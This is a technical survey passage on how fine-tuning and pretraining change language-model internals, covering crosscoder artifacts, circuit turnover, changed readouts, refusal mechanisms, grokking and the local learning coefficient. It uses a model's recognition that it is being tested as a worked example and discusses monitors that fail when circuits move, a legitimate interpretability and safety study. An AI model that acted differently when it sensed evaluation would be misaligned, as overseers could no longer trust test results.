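Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can illustrate the problem. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a feature that is active when its input looks like a test of an AI system. Suppose also that the base model, which has read about exams and benchmarks, has the same feature at a fifth of the strength. When active, the feature adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. If the true length is b and the crosscoder rebuilds it as x, the feature contributes

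(b − x)² + λx

to the loss. This is smallest at x = b − λ/2, or at x = 0 if b is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the crosscoder gives the feature a length of 0.7 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have created evaluation awareness, when it only amplified it. A developer who believed the first account would search the fine-tuning data for the cause and might never examine the base model.

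Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared feature as two separate ones. Suppose the feature has length 1 in both models and is active with strength 2. A single shared entry adds a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. Two entries, one for each model, add the same penalty, 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, and rebuild the activations equally well. Because the loss is the same, training can produce two entries instead of the accurate single one, and the entry for the fine-tuned model then looks new.

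Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling to detect both artifacts. It takes a supposedly new feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it, β, that best accounts for the base model's activations when the feature is active. It does the same for the fine-tuned model and divides:

ratio = β(base) / β(fine-tuned)

A ratio near 0 means the base model has little along that direction, and a ratio near 1 means both models have about the same amount.

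To address this, they change how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on length and instead keeps only the largest contributions in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average. A shared entry uses one of those places and a split pair uses two, so splitting leaves fewer places for other entries. The table gives their results for both kinds of crosscoder. They counted a feature as falsely new if its ratio was above 0.6.

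| Models compared | Standard: apparently new | Standard: falsely new | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: falsely new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
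| 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Training may have added features even where the last two rows show zeros, because a BatchTopK crosscoder tends to learn shared features. An entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models lowers the total error more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. In the medical comparison, none of the crosscoder's features met the usual criterion for being new, which uses decoder norms, but 13 had ratios below 0.2.

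The features that the BatchTopK crosscoder singled out in Gemma affected the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features whose norms were largest in the chat model relative to the base model. They added groups of these features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking did not identify the features that mattered when they used the standard crosscoder.

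This correction affects the pretraining studies differently. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, which reduces the pressure to shrink them, and their probe results support the norms. He and colleagues used the same penalty. Bayazit and colleagues give the standard loss, so some of the features that seemed specific to one checkpoint may be halves of a shared one. Measured effects can't rule this out, because a feature whose direction has zero length at a checkpoint can't have any measured effect there.

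### What would justify calling a feature new

Even a clean result from a BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't prove that a feature is new. One of the Gemma chat model's features responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its strength was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Fine-tuning may have created this feature, or it may have changed when an existing feature for personal questions is active. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish these two possibilities. In the standard crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of features, one from each model, that had nearly the same direction. In most pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts. Some of these pairs were split copies of a shared feature, but others suggest that the chat model uses an old direction in new contexts.

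Latent scaling can also make a relocated feature look new. It tests the base model only along the fine-tuned model's direction, so if the base model encodes the same property along another direction, the ratio will be close to zero.

The missing test is a fresh probe on the earlier checkpoint. The researcher labels texts by the property itself, such as whether the user is asking about the model's own experiences, and trains a linear probe on the earlier activations. The texts should vary in wording so that no single word gives the answer away. To count as evidence that the feature already existed, the probe must beat one that sees only the words and one trained on an untrained network's activations. Together with the strength of the later direction in the earlier checkpoint, its result separates the four cases:

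| Explanation | Fresh probe on the earlier checkpoint | Later direction in the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| New | no better than the controls | absent |
| Amplified | better than the controls | present but weaker |
| Relocated | better than the controls | absent |
| Newly resolved by the tool | better than the controls | about as strong |

The probes should cover every layer, because a feature that had moved from another layer would look new if only one layer were examined. The crosscoders that Ge, Bayazit, Minder and their colleagues mainly relied on each covered a single middle layer, so they have this problem. A failed probe is evidence only against a linear encoding. Showing that the earlier checkpoint used the property requires an intervention, even if a probe finds it.

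By this standard, subject number in Pythia is a good candidate for a new feature. In several of He and colleagues' sets of agreement sentences, a probe on the final activations was near chance at the start of training and succeeded within the first few hundred steps, before the model's answers improved. The evidence that the Gemma chat features are new is weaker, because the base model has little along those particular directions but may represent the same properties along others.

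## When has an algorithm been rerouted or replaced?

A network can keep all its features and still change how it uses them. In the John and Mary task, a different head could take over copying "Mary" to the output. This is component turnover, in which different components do the same job within an unchanged algorithm. In a changed readout, the network would still represent John as the repeated name but start to answer "John". In algorithm replacement, it would stop crossing out the repeated name and find the receiver by another procedure, such as the sums and differences in Adhikari's two-headed network.

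These changes differ in how much of an earlier description of the network they invalidate. Component turnover makes only the list of parts out of date. After a changed readout, the account of what the network represents still holds, but the account of how it uses those representations to produce an answer does not. After algorithm replacement, the description of the computation's steps is wrong.

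### Component turnover

To demonstrate component turnover, a researcher has to show that a component has stopped doing its job and that the same algorithm still explains the behaviour, with other components now doing that job. Tigges and colleagues were the first to test this systematically across the pretraining of language models. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at each of the 154 checkpoints, on four tasks. One was the John and Mary task. In the others, the models had to choose between "he" and "she" for a named person, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

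For each connection in the network, the researchers estimated how much the model's answer would change if that connection carried the signal from an altered sentence. They then kept the smallest set of connections with the largest estimated effects that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

Heads kept changing roles after performance had levelled off. One example was the head in Pythia-160M that stopped copying names. Another was the model's main successor head, a head that turns an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "11" into "12". It lost this function towards the end of training, as a head six layers higher was gaining it.

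To check whether the algorithm had survived, Tigges and colleagues turned each step of the John and Mary procedure into a percentage. They used path patching, which disables a component's signal only along a chosen route. For the step in which S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, the percentage is

share = (loss of Mary's lead from disabling the S-inhibition heads' signals to the name movers) / (loss from disabling all earlier components' signals to the name movers)

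If the first loss were 1.5 and the second 2, the share would be 75%. The heads were identified afresh at each checkpoint by what they did, so a new head in an old role counted towards the share. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. In models with 160 million weights or more, none of the shares shifted sharply when heads swapped roles.

This is good evidence that the algorithm outlasted its components on this task, though with a share of 50%, a second procedure could have been running alongside the known one. They ran this test only on the John and Mary task, and the result may have been different on the task with the years. In most models, the successor behaviour of the heads in the circuit for the years task eventually declined while performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been doing the same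 work with larger effects, but the models may also have come to rely on something else.

A study of continual pretraining, in which developers resume the original kind of training on new text, seems to contradict this picture of stability. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained three finished models for ten epochs (passes through the data) on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia articles. In the smallest, a Llama model with a billion weights, they traced the circuit that completes "The name of the current head of state of France is" and the same sentence for 15 other countries. They took the circuit to be the 50,000 highest-scoring connections. After one epoch, most of the original connections had dropped out, and the overlap with the original circuit kept falling.

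Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training repeatedly rewrote the circuitry for recalling facts. They found that different connections came to matter most, which doesn't establish that the network adopted a new algorithm. A connection that barely makes the top 50,000 can drop out after a small change in its score. The overlap measure also falls quickly. If half the connections change, the two circuits share 25,000 of 75,000 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.33. Li and Subramani found even less overlap between circuits extracted from a single, unchanged network with two discovery methods.

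Mousavi and colleagues also tested whether the original connections could still produce the right name. They ran the base model's circuit with the weights of each later checkpoint and counted how often the right name was among its top ten predictions. The circuit did best with weights from the last epochs, so the original connections still worked when most of them no longer ranked among the most important. The algorithm may still have changed, because the same connections with different weights can carry out a different procedure. To find out, someone would have to write down how the base model gets from "France" to "Macron" as a causal model and test it on the later checkpoints.

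The Pythia models performed their tasks about as well after the heads swapped roles as before, but the Llama model's abilities changed. Its recall of facts rose from 30% to 40% under the standard training method, while its accuracy on unrelated tests fell from 50% to 26%. Some of the turnover in the Llama model may therefore reflect learning or damage.

Learning a task for the first time is a different case, because a model that couldn't do the task before had no algorithm to replace. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that when a task is new to a model, the neurons researchers identify before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that govern the task afterwards.

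### A changed readout

To show that training changed a readout, a researcher needs a property that the network represents in the same way before and after training, while its answer about that property changes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for this in six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether a human or an AI wrote each of 641 German texts, made up of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

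Laubrock measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text with a statistic called d′, which comes from the psychology of perception. Take one AI text and one human text at random. The AUC is the probability that the model leans more towards "AI" for the AI text than for the human one. Then

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a negative value means that the model tends to order the texts the wrong way round. Because d′ depends only on the order, a general reluctance to answer "AI" doesn't lower it.

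Probes on the models' activations separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats (about 83% of pairs in the right order) and 3.70 for the textbook summaries (over 99%). The models' own answers were often close to chance, even before post-training. After post-training, they were worse in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, and d′ fell by 0.34 on average. A fall of that size would take a model that ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly down to 50%. The average decline stayed fairly similar when Laubrock reworded the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings.

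Laubrock trained probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other to see whether the representation had changed. At the text positions, the probes' d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any layer. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. So the representation of the text seemed to stay the same while the computation that produces the answer changed.

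The probe result is less conclusive than it looks. For the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, most probes scored at or near the maximum, where small losses wouldn't show. The chats are a better test, and no model's probe score fell by more than 0.16 on them. But classifiers given only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. The probes may therefore be detecting the words of the text, which post-training would hardly remove, rather than any inference by the network about who wrote it.

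### Stitching and patching

Laubrock also located the change with two techniques that don't depend on probes. Model stitching runs the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another as a single network. The two parts need no adapter between them because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights. Activation patching is the operation used in the interchange interventions described earlier. Here it replaces one checkpoint's activations, only at chosen positions after a given layer, with those recorded from another checkpoint on the same prompt.

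In Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, the lower layers were enough to produce the difference in how well the base and fine-tuned models judged the textbook summaries. The base model had a d′ of 0.43, and the model after supervised fine-tuning had a d′ of −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, while a hybrid with the first 8 from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base scored −0.50. If post-training had changed only the last stage of processing, the upper layers should have determined how well the hybrids judged.

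The patching results explain how a change in the lower layers can still be a change in readout. The table gives the d′ of each version of Apertus after activations were swapped at layer 16.

| Activations exchanged | Base model, receiving from the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, receiving from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| At the question after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

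Replacing the text's activations made almost no difference, but replacing the question's activations reversed the two models' results. A layer applies the same weights at every position. Training can therefore change how information moves from the text to the question while hardly changing the text's activations.

Laubrock found the same pattern at layer 16 in OLMo 2, the other model tested. Some hybrids fell outside the range of their two parent models, as with the −0.42 in the table, so the exact effect sizes are not very reliable. In a control task that fine-tuning had barely affected, the stitched models stayed close to their parents. This suggests that stitching doesn't damage judgments in general, though judgments near chance may be easier to disturb.

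In a further experiment, a small amount of training redirected a readout. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news articles. The model's d′ on the newspaper segments was −0.06 without the judgments and 2.18 with them. On the chats, the same training lowered d′ to −0.58, because the cues that indicate AI authorship in news articles indicate human authorship in chat messages.

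### When the representation changes too

Changes in readout are not always clearly separate from changes in representation. In the lower half of Apertus, patching the text's activations transferred part of the difference (22% to 46% when the base model was the recipient). In the Gemma 3 models, post-training noticeably altered the activations at the text. For these models, the transferred probes are the only evidence that the representation survived.

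Laubrock also found that post-training improved the models' judgments of whether statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the base models classified these statements perfectly, but the models' answers often didn't match the probes' classifications. OLMo 2's base model had a d′ of 0.80 and Apertus's had −0.88, meaning that Apertus tended to treat false statements as truer than true ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised these to 3.36 and 4.54, the latter being the highest value possible with that number of statements. Laubrock interprets this as the repair of a faulty readout.

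In OLMo 2, however, much of the repair was in the representation of the statement. When the base model received only the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the words of the statement, it gained 82% of the improvement, so its own upper layers could use the new representation. In Apertus and the two Gemma 3 models, the same substitution transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement.

The perfect probes may not show that the network had combined the word "not" with the fact it negates. Every statement in the set contained a negation, so a probe could classify them all by checking whether the city and the country belong together and answering "false" if they do. Probes that Laubrock trained on ordinary statements ordered the negated ones the wrong way round in both base models, and the right way round after fine-tuning. The reversal in the base models was far from complete, so they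 may have taken some account of the negation. But if fine-tuning taught them to reverse the verdict when a statement contains "not", it added a step to the algorithm. Training and testing a probe on a mixture of ordinary and negated statements would help to distinguish a repaired readout from a new step.

### Algorithm replacement

A network has replaced an algorithm only if the old procedure no longer explains its behaviour and another procedure, which didn't explain it before, now does. The network's answers may stay the same. The best-known candidate is grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and later learns a general rule. For language models, the closest candidate involves in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model continues with "small".

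Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for in-context learning. An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as in the "Mary Smith" example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented evidence that such heads play a major role in in-context learning beyond literal copying. A function vector head produces a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite", which later layers apply to the new word.

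Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score a head for induction, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how strongly the head attended, at each repeated token, to the token that came after its first occurrence. To score it as a function vector head, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples and inserted that average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. The score was the increase in the probability of the right answer.

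They then disabled the highest-scoring function vector heads and induction heads, except those that also scored highly on the other measure. Disabling the function vector heads made the models much worse at learning from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

Many of the function vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores were high earlier in training and fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a network learn the more complex function vector mechanism, which then replaces induction because it works better.

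Their measurements establish that individual heads changed function, but not that the network replaced its algorithm for learning from examples, because those heads may never have been important to that algorithm. The answer depends on whether disabling induction heads at early checkpoints would have destroyed whatever ability the network then had to learn from examples. Other heads still perform induction in the finished models, and disabling them in the larger models reduces how much a long context helps the model predict ordinary text. The 2022 paper used that benefit as its measure of in-context learning, so much of its disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt comes from the difference in tests rather than from a change in the networks.

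Refusal is a second candidate. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, each by three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training that added written reasoning before the decision, and ORPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. For each trained model, they calculated a refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. In all three base models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning.

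The components involved also differed between training methods in Llama-3.1-8B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had by far the largest effect, and it promoted refusal. With ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. But in Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated after every method Nguyen and colleagues used, so the method alone doesn't determine the type of circuit.

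These models share a starting point, and none of them is a later stage of another. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce refusal through different mechanisms, but not that it ever replaced one mechanism with another. Nguyen and colleagues also used only one random seed, so they can't tell how much two runs of the same method would differ, and they trained the ORPO models on fewer prompts. Different components could also carry out the same procedure. The strongest reason to think the procedures differ is that a model that writes out its reasons first can use them in its decision.

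*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares the released versions of an OLMo model, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning to two later kinds of training. The base model hardly refused anything. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction. The directions at later stages remained closely aligned with it, although they had a stronger effect on refusal. This suggests that the model acquired a mechanism and then kept it, but the network could have changed how it calculates the direction while the direction itself stayed stable.

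### Which of these counts as reorganization?

Under the working definition, any of these changes is a reorganization at some level of description. But people who say a network's cognition has reorganized usually mean that it now computes its answers differently, so the relevant level is the algorithm. Algorithm replacement therefore counts as cognitive reorganization, while component turnover doesn't.

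A changed readout qualifies if the old description covered how the network gets from the property to its answer, and the network no longer does it that way. For example, a network can still represent who wrote the text but no longer answer according to that representation. Laubrock's authorship results don't quite meet this condition. Many of the base models' answers were already close to chance, and nobody had worked out how the models produced them, so there was no valid description of the readout that post-training could have made false.

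Algorithm replacement therefore best fits the term "cognitive reorganization", but it has the weakest evidence in language models. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for changes at different levels. Tigges and colleagues and Mousavi and colleagues used the same method to score connections. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm's steps still worked and reported a stable algorithm, while Mousavi and colleagues counted which connections ranked highest and reported continual reorganization. Their findings differ because they measured different things, so both can be true of the same kind of network.

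People also disagree because what counts as noise depends on their purpose. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that anyone who studies a phenomenon across random seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. An engineer whose monitor depends on one name-copying head can't ignore those details, and will reasonably say that the network has reorganized when that head stops copying names.

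Better experiments could settle part of the dispute, starting with the heads that Yin and Steinhardt tracked. The Pythia checkpoints are public, and the two candidate mechanisms should produce different results. For instance, if researchers shuffle the labels in the examples, inserting a function vector should restore the right answer only at checkpoints where later layers can already use one. The case for a replaced algorithm would be much stronger if early checkpoints fail this test but still learn from examples, and lose that ability when researchers disable their induction heads.

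## Can smooth weight change produce a sudden change in function?

Smooth weight change can produce a sudden change in function, and researchers understand several of the ways this happens. Reorganization can mean new features, replaced algorithms, changed goals or abrupt function change. The first three describe what changes, while the fourth describes how fast, so it can accompany any of the others or none of them. Someone who predicts that a network's cognition will suddenly reorganize is claiming both what will change and how fast, and evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

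The pace inside a network can also differ from the pace of its behaviour, which gives four combinations:

| | Behaviour changes gradually or not yet | Behaviour changes abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Internals change gradually | Pythia-1B slowly gets better at matching brackets | A small network suddenly solves new addition problems after a long build-up |
| Internals change abruptly | Pythia-6.9B represents subject number by step 512, while its answers are still at chance | BERT's attention heads suddenly line up with grammar, and its grammatical judgments soon improve |

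The two cases on the left are less certain. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes Pythia-1B's progress with brackets as partial and gradual, but a score can rise gradually even if the internal change is abrupt. He and colleagues used probes to find the result on subject number, and the model's answers did catch up later. An abrupt internal change that never showed in behaviour would worry safety researchers most, because no test of outputs could detect it.

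BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, is the clearest example of abrupt change in both structure and function. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found that some of its attention heads come to attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, for example from "nests" to "ugly" in a phrase about ugly nests. This structure appeared in a brief window at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between steps 20,000 and 30,000 of runs followed for 300,000 steps. The model's accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences then rose sharply. A penalty that kept the structure from forming also kept the model from handling complex grammar, which suggests that the model needed the structure to do so.

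Their internal score counts a head as correct only if the right word gets the largest share of its attention, so a smooth shift in attention could make the score jump. They also date each transition by finding where a curve's slope increases most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. But they report that the transitions remain when they use continuous measures.

### Scores with thresholds

Suppose a model has to write an answer of 30 tokens, and a test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is

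p³⁰

As p rises in equal steps from 0.90 to 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, the score rises from 0.04 to 0.11, 0.29 and 0.74. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by 0.9 at each step, from 3.0 to 0.3. The model improves steadily, but most of the gain in the score comes in the last step.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this reasoning to challenge claims about emergent abilities, which larger models in a family have and smaller ones seem to lack. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted as correct only if all four or five digits were right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions also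 showed that the smaller models scored above chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases appeared under either exact match, the score used in the example above, or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

Thresholds don't explain every jump, however. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticizes the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the range of scores by the median step between successive models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result, 8.5, is too low to count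 as emergence, even though the last model scored 70 points higher than the one before it.

Checkpoints of single models also provide evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through pretraining on two sets of exam questions. Accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities of the answers improved only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence that the point at which improvement starts is real, but weaker evidence of a jump, since performance can improve slowly from that point.

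Chance can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained with different random seeds and scored each on a continuous measure, its largest loss on any single token. The runs still fell into separate clusters. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a jump because one run happened to land in the better cluster.

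Thresholded scores can still be valid. If the 30 tokens are a bank account number, an answer with 29 correct tokens is useless, and a rise from 4% to 74% is a real change in what the model can do. But that rise isn't evidence of a sudden change in the weights.

### Hidden progress in grokking

A thresholded score can't explain grokking, because the loss on new examples is continuous and also drops suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the others. At around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

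Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm of the finished network. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + ... + cos(w₅(a + b − c))

where each w is 2π/113 multiplied by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. For 100 + 20 and c = 7, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If the five terms have equal weight, the total is 5. For c = 8, the cosines partly cancel and the total is about −2.

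Because they knew which five frequencies mattered, they could look for the algorithm at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only these frequencies (and a constant) remain in its logits, and it falls as the new algorithm gets better. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when these frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide training into three phases:

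1. Memorization, up to epoch 1,400. The training loss falls, and removing the five frequencies makes little difference.
2. Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss hardly change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall.
3. Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The remains of the memorized solution disappear, and the test loss drops suddenly.

Weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, appears to cause the cleanup. The new circuit needs smaller weights than memorization does, so once it works, weight decay tends to remove the memorized solution. The network did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. With enough training data, the delay between learning the training examples and solving new ones disappeared.

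In this network, one algorithm replaced another, and most of the replacement happened gradually while the test loss stayed flat. But during cleanup, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply and the weights quickly became more concentrated on a few frequencies. So the network belongs in the "gradual internals" row of the table only while the new circuit was forming.

These measures can't yet give advance warning of a sudden change. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished algorithm to define them, and they had no way to predict when the test loss would drop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually analyse the mechanism at the end of training and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

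### Plateaus that end quickly

A network can also improve suddenly because learning itself speeds up. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, proved this for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and it should learn to multiply the input by s. The error depends on how far the product u = ab is from s. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

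b × (s − ab)

and changes b at a rate proportional to a × (s − ab). If both weights are tiny, neither can grow quickly, because changing one has almost no effect on the output while the other is near zero. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until u gets close to s and the error runs out.

If a and b start out equal, the product at time t is

u(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is its starting value and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. With s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, two starting values give these results:

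| Starting value u₀ | Steps to reach 10% of s | Steps to reach 50% | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,199 | 2,298 | 3,396 |
| 0.000001 | 5,809 | 6,908 | 8,006 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2,200 steps in both cases, and only the plateau before it differs. The second network seems to change more abruptly because its rise takes up a smaller part of the whole run.

Weaker relationships, those with a smaller strength s, also take longer to learn. Starting from 0.000001, a network with s = 0.5 needs about 13,100 steps to get halfway, nearly twice as many as with s = 1. A network that learns several relationships of different strengths can therefore improve in stages separated by plateaus, even though its weights follow the same rule throughout.

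Unlike in grokking, no circuit is complete before the behaviour changes. During the plateau, u grows by a constant percentage per step but stays tiny, and the behaviour follows it exactly. A researcher who plotted u on a logarithmic scale would see steady growth and could predict the rise.

A linear network can't do most of what a language model does, and the formula assumes specially arranged starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also worked reasonably well for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a non-linear network on the same task. They warn that the non-linear result probably depends on the task.

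### The local learning coefficient

Detecting an internal transition as it happens requires a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the finished mechanism. The leading candidate is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's weights.

Take all the settings of the weights near a good solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to

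ε^λ

If the loss is w² for a single weight w, then w must lie within √ε of zero to keep the loss below ε, and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to lie within ε^(1/4) of zero, which is a wider range for small ε, and λ = 1/4. If the weight has no effect, λ = 0. In the linear network above, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Near a solution, the loss therefore constrains only one combination of the two weights, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

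The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates it on n examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy,

F = n × L + λ × ln n

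where L is the average loss per example in that region. A more complex solution (one with a higher λ) therefore has to earn its place with a lower loss.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's but a coefficient 10 higher. With 8,000 examples, A has the lower free energy by 9.9, which makes it about 19,000 times as probable as B. With 10,000 examples, B has the lower free energy by 7.9 and is about 2,700 times as probable as A. Each added example changes the free energy difference only slightly, but over these 2,000 examples nearly all the probability moves from A to B. This is a phase transition in a sense close to the one physicists use.

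### Catching transitions as they happen

Developmental interpretability is a research agenda that studies how structure forms in a network during training. Its proponents hope to detect each internal transition when it occurs. Researchers could then work out what had changed, and developers could stop training if the new structure looked dangerous. The agenda requires only that enough structure forms in transitions to make them a useful way of organizing the search.

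Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried this on a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLPs. To estimate λ at a checkpoint, they sampled nearby weight settings, favouring those with a low loss, and measured how much higher the average loss was than the loss at the checkpoint. They treated each plateau in the curve of λ over training as a boundary between stages.

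They found five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. Heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, before training levelled off in the fifth. Training with other seeds gave similar stages. Ge and colleagues later used crosscoders to find the same order in much larger Pythia models.

So λ can pick out periods when interpretable structure forms, at least in a small network. Hoogland and colleagues still had to use some judgment to find the boundaries, both in smoothing the curve and in choosing how flat it must be to count as a plateau. The theory also defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training usually isn't at one.

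Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the coefficient for single heads in the same kind of model. The heads' curves started out similar and gradually separated. Grouping the heads by curve shape reproduced the types the researchers had identified by other means. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many phrases.

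Wang and colleagues also used the method to correctly predict a difference between two induction heads. The heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a higher coefficient on computer code. When they disabled that head, the model's worst-affected predictions involved more punctuation and special characters than when they disabled the other. They caution that nobody knows the true coefficients of such models, so they trust the order of the estimates more than the values.

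More recent work has connected the coefficient to grokking and begun to test it on larger models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats memorization and generalization as two competing regions of weight space, derives formulas for λ in simple networks, and reports that the estimated coefficient tracks when generalization begins. *Patterning* (2026) emphasizes that when two algorithms have the same loss, λ determines which one the Bayesian learner favours. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes the evidence that the coefficient tracks transitions as preliminary and from relatively small networks.

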